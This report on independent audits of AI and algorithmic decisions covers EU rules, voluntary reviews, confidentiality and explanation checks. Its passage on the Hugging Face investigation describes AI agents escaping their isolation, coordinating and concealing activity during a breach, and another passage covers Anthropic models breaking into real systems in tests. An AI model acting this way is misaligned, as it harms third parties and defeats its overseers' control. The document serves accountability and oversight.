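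The audit rules in the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to very large platforms and search engines. Each must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The platform chooses the auditor, but Article 37 excludes firms that have recently sold it other services connected with the matters under audit, and bans fees that depend on the result. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out what it will change and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

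The platform may cut confidential details from the published report, but it must then send the complete version to the European Commission and its national regulator, with reasons for the cuts. Local Law 144 has no such requirement, so nobody in government automatically sees what a New York employer left out of its summary.

Under SB 315, signed in July 2026, Illinois will also require large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. A lender with its own small scoring model is not a frontier developer, so these audits are unlikely to cover its decision to refuse an applicant.

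### Researcher access by statute

NTIA noted in 2024 that the Digital Services Act treats researchers' access to platform data as indispensable in some circumstances. Article 40 of the Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for data that is not public. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights, and they must publish the results free of charge.

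If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative. The detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025.

This is the most independent way to obtain internal data, because the company neither chooses nor pays the researcher. However, a regulator has to approve the question first. A tenants' association would probably need a university partner, although researchers at non-profit bodies can use a simpler rule for data that is already public on the platform. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing access to public data.

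The right does not cover banks, credit bureaus or most hiring software. A researcher could use it to study how a designated platform distributes job advertisements, but not how the invented lender scores applicants.

### Audits by invitation

A company that no audit law covers can still commission an audit, but it decides which questions to pay for and can look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for leniency, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

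In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic said it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. It added that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, which may give it other reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

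Refusing payment removes only part of the problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, takes no fees from companies for its assessments, yet Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. Gyges's reasons are that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR discloses), and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has since published conclusions that were surely unwelcome to Anthropic, which counts against the idea that friendships decide the results but does not answer the objection about withdrawal. That objection also weakens a comparison Anthropic's chief executive had made between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

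### Terms to settle beforehand

An auditor with no legal right to access has only the rights in its agreement with the company. It should settle the terms below before it sees any data, while it can still refuse the work. The right-hand column gives invented terms for an audit of the lender.

| Term | What to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The questions, what is excluded, and who can add a question later | Do refusal rates differ by district, and do refusal letters name the factors that mattered most? |
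| Versions | Which system the auditor tests, and notice of any change | The rule in use from January to June 2026 |
| Queries | How many, how fast, and what comes back | 20,000 altered applications, with scores |
| Logs | Who selects the records, and how the auditor can check for gaps | Every application from the period, extracted with the auditor present |
| Time | Days of access, and a right to return | Six weeks, plus one week after the first draft |
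| Pay | Who pays, how much, and when | A fixed fee, half of it in advance |
| Publication | Who decides, and by what date | The auditor publishes within 60 days, after the lender has had 14 days to correct facts |
| Redaction | Permitted grounds, who settles disputes, and whether the auditor can disclose the cuts | Personal data and agreed secrets only, with every cut marked |

Experiments by Goyal and colleagues showed that the number of queries and the depth of access an auditor needs depend on the question. Auditors also need to keep track of versions, even when they review only a document. Anthropic planned to revise its February 2026 risk report after METR had reviewed it, so METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review, with an appendix on the differences. METR also promised a further update if the final public report contained changes that affected its opinion.

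### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates most of these terms. The agents were supposed to work in isolation on a hacking test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement in unusual detail.

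The parties agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes.

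The public has to rely largely on OpenAI's account of why its safeguards failed. According to Fortune (2026), that account shows that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later and that its monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But advisers who help a company with its own report cannot replace an investigator who can publish separately.

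The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers first received about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that behaved differently. The researchers pointed out the gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all.

On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check for missing records, they took 100 random messages and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor of the lender could similarly collect refusal letters from applicants and check that each appears in the lender's data.

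The researchers could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented outsiders from rerunning the agents under different conditions. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the team delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose own agents had used the message board. The AI analysis contained mistakes that the team took some time to notice, and METR expects that others remain.

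METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public version of the report, while the private version had more than 100. METR could state whether important material was missing, and it reported that nothing important had been cut beyond what the text acknowledged.

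The investigators knew that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they write in the report that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader cannot tell which sentences would have been more critical if they had had a legal right of access.

The investigators had no right to demand access. The investigation took place because OpenAI agreed to it, and OpenAI continued to agree as it ran well beyond the original two days. Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach did not even trigger a mandatory report under California's SB 53, which defines "critical safety incidents" narrowly.

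### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developer did not intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

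The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Summarising the review as "outside experts agree risk is low" would be accurate but would omit its main criticism.

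Some of the evidence was in examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. These examples made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but readers cannot examine them. Reviewers who work from a company's report also cannot learn about anything the company did not write down.

METR had much better access for its next assessment. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). During that period, Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Under the new terms, the company cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require some redactions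 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

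METR published its October assessment in full but had seen little. It saw much more for the November assessment, though it could publish only part of the evidence. An auditor should therefore negotiate access and publication together, since a company that grants one may offset that by restricting the other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress ask for the full version. That resembles the arrangement for platform audits in the EU, where a public authority sees material that the public cannot.

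Outside review can be useful before the reviewer reaches any conclusion. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

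### The companies' case for limits

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that other details, such as how much computing power the company uses, are commercially sensitive. It presents deep access for a few evaluators as the alternative to publishing everything. Secrets can leak even when outsiders can only submit queries. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which queries were enough to reconstruct features of a model, extract some of its training data or train a cheaper imitation. NTIA adds that an audit of lending decisions may expose applicants' personal data, and concludes that companies need to vet researchers and limit what they can do.

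These are good reasons to control who sees the material and how, but much weaker reasons to let the company decide alone. In a voluntary audit, the company usually judges its own claim to secrecy, without review by a supervisory authority or court. An agreement can fix this by naming a neutral person to settle disputes over redactions, and secure review arrangements can let an auditor inspect material without taking a copy.

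The argument for secrecy is also stronger for some systems than for others. Publishing details of how a frontier model was trained could help a competitor or an attacker. A lender whose model has four inputs and a pass mark has less to lose. It can show the rule to an auditor without publishing it to applicants. Even if the rule were published, most applicants could not game it by falsely claiming ten years at the same address, because the lender would notice.

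### Testing without permission

Researchers can test a system without the company's invitation by opening accounts, submitting test cases and comparing the results. Companies often forbid this in their terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article on AI accountability researcher Deb Raji's work, reports that some companies have invoked anti-hacking laws or filed civil suits to stop outside auditors from collecting data.

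The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, punishes unauthorised access to computers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. A federal district court held that breaking a website's terms of service would not by itself violate the Act. The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* a year later, but NTIA observes that the case law has not fully dispelled researchers' fears.

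Those fears are reasonable, because neither ruling stops a company from suing for breach of contract or closing the tester's accounts. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a test for discrimination is not clearly security research, and the policy does not bind private companies. Testing a bank carries a further risk, because a knowingly false statement on a loan application can be a federal crime. Someone who wants to test the invented lender with fictitious applicants needs legal advice first. Real applicants who share their own letters take far less risk.

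A safe harbour would protect people who test AI systems in good faith and follow certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes two kinds. In the legal kind, AI companies promise not to sue researchers. This is of little use if a company can still stop the research by suspending their accounts, so in the technical kind, companies promise not to do that. A university or another trusted body can vouch for researchers under the technical kind, so that the company does not decide which critics are protected.

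Companies worry that attackers would pose as researchers, so Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to depend on following established good practice. They also want lawmakers to ensure that victims still have someone to hold liable. But the conditions should suit the test. It makes sense to require someone who finds a way to extract personal data to tell the company before publishing. If a researcher finds that a lender rejects applicants from one district more often, however, a long compulsory delay would mostly protect the lender. Protecting testers from prosecution or third-party lawsuits would take legislation, because a company's promise cannot do so.

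### Who checks the auditors

Nobody needs a licence to call themselves an AI auditor. In 2021, Raji proposed a national incident reporting system, an oversight board to certify auditors and set standards, and access to company data through a regulator. She suggested the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, because it already had powers to obtain data, which it could share with certified auditors. This access would have helped auditors who act for affected communities and have no contract with the company.

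Brundage and colleagues made a similar proposal for frontier AI in January 2026. They recommend an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialisms, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US listed companies. The new body would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, which would discourage auditors from approving whatever their clients wanted.

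Accreditation could also shut people out. A union or tenants' association may know exactly which decisions look wrong but lack the money for accreditation. It would be better to require accreditation only for access to confidential material and let anyone test a system from the outside. Regulators can judge these outside tests by their methods and data, whoever ran them.

### What a published report must disclose

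The Digital Services Act has the most useful legal checklist for audit reports. A report must identify the auditor and declare the auditor's interests, describe what the auditor examined and how, list the people consulted, and give the main findings and an overall opinion. If the auditor could not examine something or reach a conclusion about it, the report must explain why. Brundage and colleagues would also include the level of assurance and the conditions under which the conclusions remain valid, because an update can make an AI audit out of date within days.

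Readers also need to know what the company could change in a report. METR puts a statement about redactions at the top of its reports, including its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such a statement should cover whether the company could veto the report, whether it removed anything, and whether any conclusion depends on the missing material. "The company reviewed a draft" is too vague, because it could mean the company corrected a date or deleted a chapter.

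An adequate disclosure for the invented lender could fit in one paragraph. The auditor examined the rule in use from January to June 2026 and all 6,200 applications from that period, which the lender's staff extracted while the auditor watched. The lender paid a fixed fee of €40,000 and could correct facts but not conclusions. It withheld its repayment records, so the auditor could not check whether borrowers with one missed payment default often enough to justify the 15-point deduction. The findings no longer apply if the lender changes a weight or the pass mark.

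## Protecting trade secrets and personal data during a review

Companies give three main reasons for refusing outsiders access to a model: a competitor could copy it, a review could expose other customers' personal data, and applicants who learned how it makes decisions could game it. Each objection is sometimes valid, but all three mostly concern publication, and a reviewer can examine a model without publishing it.

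### Copying the model

Anyone who collects enough answers or explanations from a model can learn something about how it works. If the model is simple, very few can be enough.

The invented scoring rule has a starting value of 50 and four weights. Someone who knows that the rule is a weighted sum, and who can see scores, needs only five scores to work out all five numbers. The refused applicant scores 29. She would score 30 with €1,000 more income (one unit in the rule), 30 with a debt ratio one point lower, 32 with another year at her address, and 44 without the missed payment. The differences from 29 give the weights, and subtracting the weighted inputs from 29 gives the starting value.

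Explanations make this even quicker. If the lender tells her that she would have scored 44 without the missed payment, or 40 with a debt ratio of 31, it has revealed two of the four weights. She could normally work out the other two by comparing letters with two other applicants who have different incomes and years at their addresses.

If the lender gave only yes-or-no answers, an outsider would need more answers to copy the model, because they would have to find the points at which the decision changes. They could not recover the exact numbers, since doubling every weight, the starting value and the pass mark would leave every decision the same. But a copy that makes the same decisions would be just as useful to a competitor.

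Nobody can solve for the weights of a large language model from five answers, because it has billions of weights and the effect of each depends on many others. But a competitor can use a very large number of answers to train a cheaper imitation, as in the work that Goyal and colleagues cite. The copying objection is therefore strong when a model was expensive to develop and the reviewer wants its weights or unlimited queries, but weak for the invented lender, whose customers could reconstruct the rule from three letters.

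### Exposing other people's data

The privacy objection is serious when a reviewer compares groups, because the comparison requires many people's incomes, debts and missed payments. An applicant who checks her own record exposes nobody else's data. Removing names may not be enough, because in a small town an income and the number of years at an address could identify someone. The reviewer should ask only for the details needed to answer the question and, where possible, leave the records on the lender's machines.

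Some explanations can also reveal other people's personal data. One way to produce a counterfactual is to find the accepted applicant who most resembles the refused one and report that person's details. A lender that did this with real records would give one customer's financial details to the refused applicant.

A person who asks for an explanation also risks her own privacy, as *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper presents a way for her to retrieve the nearest accepted example from a database without revealing her details or which of them she wants to keep fixed. This would suit someone who wants to know her chances before applying for a loan. It does little for someone the lender has already refused, because the lender has her details.

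### Gaming the rule

Applicants can game a rule if they can change an input without changing what it is meant to measure. If the applicant learns that a missed payment lowers her score by 15 points and pays on time from then on, the lender gets a more reliable borrower. The debt ratio is easier to exploit. She could pay off part of her bank debt with money borrowed from a relative, lower her recorded ratio from 42 to 31, and score exactly 40 while owing as much as before.

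The objection to disclosure is strongest for fraud checks, since a criminal who knows what amount triggers a check can stay just below it. That is a good reason to keep the threshold from the public, but not from an auditor.

### Ways to examine a model without publishing it

| Arrangement | Who sees what | What people must trust | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to an authority or court | Officials or judges see the disputed material; the applicant sees what they release | The officials' skill and care | Low for the applicant, but often slow | Established in law |
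| Protective order | The other side's lawyers and experts see the material but cannot pass it on | That they will obey the order | High, especially if the parties argue over terms | Common in US commercial lawsuits |
| Neutral expert | The expert sees the material; both sides see the findings | The expert's competence and choice of tests | The expert's fee and time | Established in courts |
| Secure room | Approved reviewers see the material on site and take no copies | That the company shows them the right version | Travel, supervision and expert time | In use |
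| Auditor's code on the company's machines | The auditor sees the results; the company sees the code | That the company ran it on the real model and data | Modest for a simple test | Ordinary software; proof of an honest run is harder |
| Cryptographic proof | The recipient sees the result and the proof, but not the model | The mathematics, the software and the link to the real decision | Heavy computing for the company; cheap to check for small models | Research prototypes |

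EU law requires an authority or court to weigh trade-secret claims, but these bodies may lack the technical skill to notice errors in the system under review. A neutral expert can provide that skill. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered the maker of a breathalyser to disclose its source code for independent review, and the reviewers found significant errors. But the affected person may have no say in what the expert tests.

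Secure rooms work best when reviewers can use their normal tools. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that AI tools could summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly, though the auditor then has to trust the summary. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire.

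If the lender will not release its records, an auditor could write a program that compares refusal rates by district, which the lender could run itself, returning only a table. The table should leave out very small groups, whose members might be identifiable. The auditor should also include some applications with known scores, as a regulator would when checking a copy of the system.

Special hardware can provide stronger evidence by signing a statement of which program ran. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this shifts trust to the chip vendor's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attack, and it works only on certain chips. The signature also cannot show that the lender supplied genuine records.

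### Source code under a protective order

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey had to decide whether a murder defendant's expert could examine a company's source code. A laboratory could not analyse the DNA on a revolver by traditional methods, so prosecutors turned to Cybergenetics' program TrueAllele, which linked the DNA to Pickett. TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did.

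Cybergenetics offered an inspection on restrictive terms. The expert would view the code on a stand-alone computer, under supervision and video surveillance, and could take notes only by hand. A breach would carry an automatic $1 million penalty. The company dropped some conditions, including a requirement that the expert hand over any notes, but the prosecution still insisted on the penalty and on $3 million of liability insurance.

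The company's founder, who was also the prosecution's expert witness, estimated that reading all of the code's roughly 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. He offered this as a reason not to disclose the code, but the court took it as evidence that an expert with a pen and paper could not review it properly.

The defence also accepted a stand-alone computer, but wanted its expert to be able to use software and copy relevant lines into a report. The defence's proposed order excluded anyone with a commercial interest in a competing product, kept court filings under seal and provided for civil and criminal sanctions for wilful breaches. While the two sides tried to agree, the trial court postponed oral argument at least seven times.

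The appeal judges ruled for Pickett. They held that a defendant who shows a particular need can have the source code, test records, bug reports and change logs under a protective order. A trial judge must consider:

1. whether there is a rational basis for the request, including expert support;
2. how specific it is;
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property;
4. any other factors unique to the case.

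In the judges' view, intellectual property law protects a company from its competitors, and a protective order can do that without keeping the code from the defence. They also explained that testing the program's outputs was not enough, because a likelihood ratio has no true value to check against, whereas a laboratory can check a breathalyser against a blood test. Credit scoring has a similar problem, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

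The ruling relied partly on errors that reviewers had found in other DNA programs. The makers of STRmix, one of those programs, responded that the opinion contained incorrect comments about their software (STRmix, 2021). Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021).

A federal court in Pennsylvania considered the same code that month in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021). The government told the court that Cybergenetics would not disclose the code, but attached proposed terms. According to EFF, a digital rights group that had also supported Pickett, the court ordered disclosure to the defence under a protective order.

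Most other courts had refused requests to review TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges counted eighteen that had done so, and in March 2026 a federal appeals court did the same. Writing for that court in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) held that the defence could test the program without the code. The defence had the algorithm and a log of changes to the code, and could use a computer running TrueAllele with the DNA profiles from the case and about 27,000 others. Five other programs had produced similar results.

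The New Jersey court's legal test was whether the relevant scientists, including computer scientists, generally accepted the method. The federal court's was whether the method was reliable enough to use at trial, and the defence's ability to test it mattered to that decision. A reviewer who wants source code should therefore explain what they could not learn from a working copy. For the invented lender, a working copy would be enough to find the 15-point deduction, but the change log might show who added it and why.

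### Confidentiality duties on reviewers

A confidentiality agreement should prevent reviewers from disclosing secrets while still letting them do the review. It can limit what they use the material for, exclude competitors, require secure storage and set penalties for breaches. Pickett's expert doubted that anyone in his position would accept Cybergenetics' automatic liability clause. The court noted that a federal model order for patent cases has no financial liability clause and lets reviewers print parts of the code.

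A confidentiality duty can also cover too much. The defence's own proposal in Pickett would have restricted the material to that one case. Under such a rule, an expert who found a serious bug could not warn other defendants without the court's permission, even though a single program may affect thousands of people. Prosecutors had relied on a DNA program used in New York in thousands of cases by the time a federal judge unsealed its code and a review found it unreliable.

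Reviewers should therefore agree in advance on how they may report errors that affect other people. The agreement could let an expert who examined the lender's rule tell the regulator everything, and tell the public that the lender counts some payments as missed when its own records show customers made them. The public statement would not have to include the weights or anyone's name. If a tenants' association commissioned the review, its expert alone could sign the agreement, leaving the members free to speak about their own cases.

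### What a cryptographic proof of an explanation proves

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince someone that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing the information. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs to show that explanations made with LIME, the surrogate method, were computed correctly.

If a lender used *ExpProof*, the process would be as follows:

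1. The lender publishes a "commitment", a short string computed from the model's weights. The string does not reveal the weights, but the lender cannot later substitute others that match it. The model's general structure is public.
2. The applicant sends her details and a random number. The lender combines her number with one it has already committed to and uses the result to generate altered versions of her application, so neither of them can pick convenient ones.
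3. The lender runs the model on each version *z*ᵢ to get an answer *f*(*z*ᵢ). It then finds the coefficients *w* that minimise Σ πᵢ(*f*(*z*ᵢ) − *w*·*z*ᵢ)² + ‖*w*‖₁. The weight πᵢ is larger for versions closer to her real application, and the last term favours explanations with few factors. The factors with the largest coefficients become the explanation.
4. The lender sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof that it followed these steps with the committed model.
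5. Her software checks the proof.

Fitting the surrogate inside the proof would be slow, so the lender proves only that its fit is good enough. It supplies a value that the total in step 3 cannot fall below for any choice of coefficients, and proves that its own total is very close to that value.

In the experiments, the lender took at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof on a server with 64 processors. At that speed, one server could produce 10,000 proofs in about 250 hours. The proof was about 13 kilobytes and took about 0.12 seconds to check. These figures are for tiny neural networks, with two layers of 16 units and between 14 and 23 inputs.

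LIME reveals little about why an applicant far below the approval threshold was rejected, because the model also rejects every altered version of the application that LIME tests. A variant of *ExpProof* first searches for a similar application that the model would approve, then explains the decision around that point. In the experiments, this raised the average time to generate a proof from 1.17 to 4.85 minutes.

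### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly, but a correct run can still produce a poor description of the model. The proof also does not check the applicant's details, so if the lender wrongly recorded a missed payment, she would receive a valid proof of an explanation based on false information. It does not show that the stated reason is lawful or useful to her either.

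A lender could also train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot prevent this and suggest adding a proof of how the lender trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes such a proof for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The lender proves that it trained the hidden model with the declared procedure on a particular hidden data set. The data could still be inaccurate or reflect past discrimination.

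Applicants also need to know that they all received the same commitment, and that the committed model made the actual decisions. A regulator could keep a register of commitments and compare the results in the proofs with the lender's decision records.

*ExpProof* does not hide anything that the decisions and explanations reveal. For a weighted sum like the invented rule, LIME's coefficients would nearly reveal the relative weights, so the proof would protect very little. The system is more useful for a complicated model, where each explanation reveals only a small part of the model.

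### Proofs for large models

No comparable system proves explanations of large language models. Researchers have focused on the simpler task of proving that a particular model produced a particular text. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) rated such proofs "Requires R&D" because they needed too much computing power for the largest models, and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them.

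Two systems from November have made this look more practical. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the output of a model with 32 billion parameters for a sequence of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the output but cost only about 6.4 cents. However, *Sable*'s proofs would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

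Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and Solberg reports that it works on a model with about 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof checks only one token. Song puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times what the model needs to process a prompt. FlashProve and *Sable* both require the company to use a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, which can change its answers. *Sable*'s version chose the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time.

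Song's alternative works with the model as companies normally run it and checks random samples of the computation. Under its default settings, a company could skip or falsify just under half of the computation and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and therefore more computation.

When a chatbot refuses a loan and gives a reason, even a complete proof of this kind would show only that the committed model wrote that reason, not that it was the real reason for the refusal.

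## Checking whether an explanation matches the model

A lender can apply an explanation method correctly and still give the refused applicant a poor description of its model. A company can also supply a misleading explanation on purpose, so the reviewer should choose the test cases. A reviewer who can submit applications to the model can check an explanation in five steps: reproduce the decision, change the inputs listed in the explanation, run the explanation again, try another method, and compare the result with explanations for similar applicants.

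### Reproducing the decision

The reviewer first runs the applicant's recorded details through the invented rule again, as a regulator would when checking a copy of the system. If the rule doesn't return 29, there is no point in testing the explanation yet.

The explanation must also be about the output the reviewer is testing. A credit model may produce a score, a probability of repayment and a yes-or-no decision. Another €1,000 of income would raise this applicant's score to 30 but would not change the decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to methods that divide an output among the inputs, therefore recommends checking that two explanations describe the same output and use the same list of factors before comparing them.

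The list of factors matters because a lender may treat "payment history" as one factor or as several separate fields. According to *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which deals with the reasons in US refusal notices, the attributions of the fields do not in general add up to the attribution of the group. Changing the scale is harmless. For example, multiplying every score by 10 also multiplies every attribution by 10, so their order stays the same.

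One matching decision does not prove that the reviewer has the right model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 datasets to compare pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case. In 76.8 per cent of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of the three features with the largest SHAP values, and in 8.0 per cent they had none in common. A person's sex could be among the top three for one model and not for the other. A copy of the model, or a surrogate that a reviewer builds without queries, may therefore return the right decision for different reasons. Matching several hundred recorded scores is much stronger evidence than matching one refusal.

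### Asking for the baseline

SHAP starts from a baseline applicant and replaces that person's details with the refused applicant's, one at a time. It records how much the score changes at each replacement, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the changes. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula for the attribution φⱼ of input *j*:

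φⱼ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

Here *n* is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs already replaced, and v(S) is the model's output after those replacements. The sum covers every S that does not contain *j*. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before *j*.

The invented rule is a weighted sum, so the order makes no difference. Each attribution is the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's. The table compares the applicant with the European lender's average applicant and with someone who was barely approved.

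| Factor | Her value | Average applicant | Attribution | Barely approved applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | −10 | 30 | 0 |
| Debt ratio | 42 | 30 | −12 | 40 | −2 |
| Years at address | 2 | 5 | −9 | 0 | +6 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | −12 | 0 | −15 |
| Score | 29 | 72 | −43 | 40 | −11 |

Both sums are correct, since 72 − 43 and 40 − 11 both equal 29, but the main reason changes with the comparison. When she is compared with the average applicant, her debt ratio and her missed payment are the joint largest factors, and her income counts for slightly less. When she is compared with the barely approved applicant, the missed payment accounts for more than the whole gap, her income contributes nothing, and her two years at the address count in her favour.

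One calculation explains why she scored lower than a typical applicant, and the other why she scored lower than somebody who got a loan. Both columns add up correctly, so checking the sums cannot reveal an unsuitable baseline. A reviewer must therefore ask for the baseline with every attribution.

Even "barely approved" is too vague. Another applicant with an income of 40, a debt ratio of 44, three years at the address and one missed payment would also score 40. Relative to that person, the attributions are −10, +2, −3 and 0, so income becomes the main reason and the missed payment no longer contributes. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* averages the attributions over many applicants who passed. Averaging over the two barely approved applicants here, with equal weights, gives −5, 0, +1.5 and −7.5. The reviewer needs to know which applicants the lender included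 and how it weighted them.

More complicated models add another problem, because a factor's effect can depend on the order in which the factors are replaced. Suppose the rule deducted a further 10 points from anyone with both a missed payment and a debt ratio above 40. The applicant would score 19. If the calculation starts from the first barely approved applicant, replacing the debt ratio first lowers the score by 2 points, and replacing the missed payment then lowers it by 25. In the opposite order, the missed payment lowers the score by 15 and the debt ratio by 12. SHAP averages the two orders and gives −7 for debt and −20 for the missed payment. The equal split of the extra 10 points is a convention of SHAP and isn't part of the rule.

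The replacements can also create people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has lived at one address for 25 years. The model may give odd outputs for such people, and those outputs will affect the attributions.

### Changing the inputs

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that a debt ratio of 31 would have been enough. Two queries confirm this for her case, since a ratio of 31 gives 40 and a ratio of 32 gives 39.

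The same test shows how easily a reader could misunderstand an attribution. With an average income, she would have scored 39 and still been refused the loan, although the −10 for income might suggest otherwise. An average debt ratio of 30 would have given her a score of 41, which was enough. A real application can't have the average of 0.2 missed payments, so the reviewer would enter 0 and get 44.

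Some changes matter only in combination. An income of 35 gives a score of 34, and a debt ratio of 36 gives 35, but the two together give 40. In Huang and Grote's example of discrimination, a job applicant might be rejected if the reviewer changes only her race or only her sex, but get an interview if the reviewer changes both. The number of combinations doubles with each additional feature, so ten suspect features, each with one alternative value, give 1,023 combinations to test. Huang and Grote suggest that someone with a limited number of queries could start with the most plausible suspicion or spread the queries across different kinds of feature.

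A few queries test a few claims. To measure fidelity, the reviewer compares the explanation with the model on many altered applications. Freiesleben and colleagues define it for LIME as an average squared error:

LF(g, f) = average of (g(z) − f(z))²

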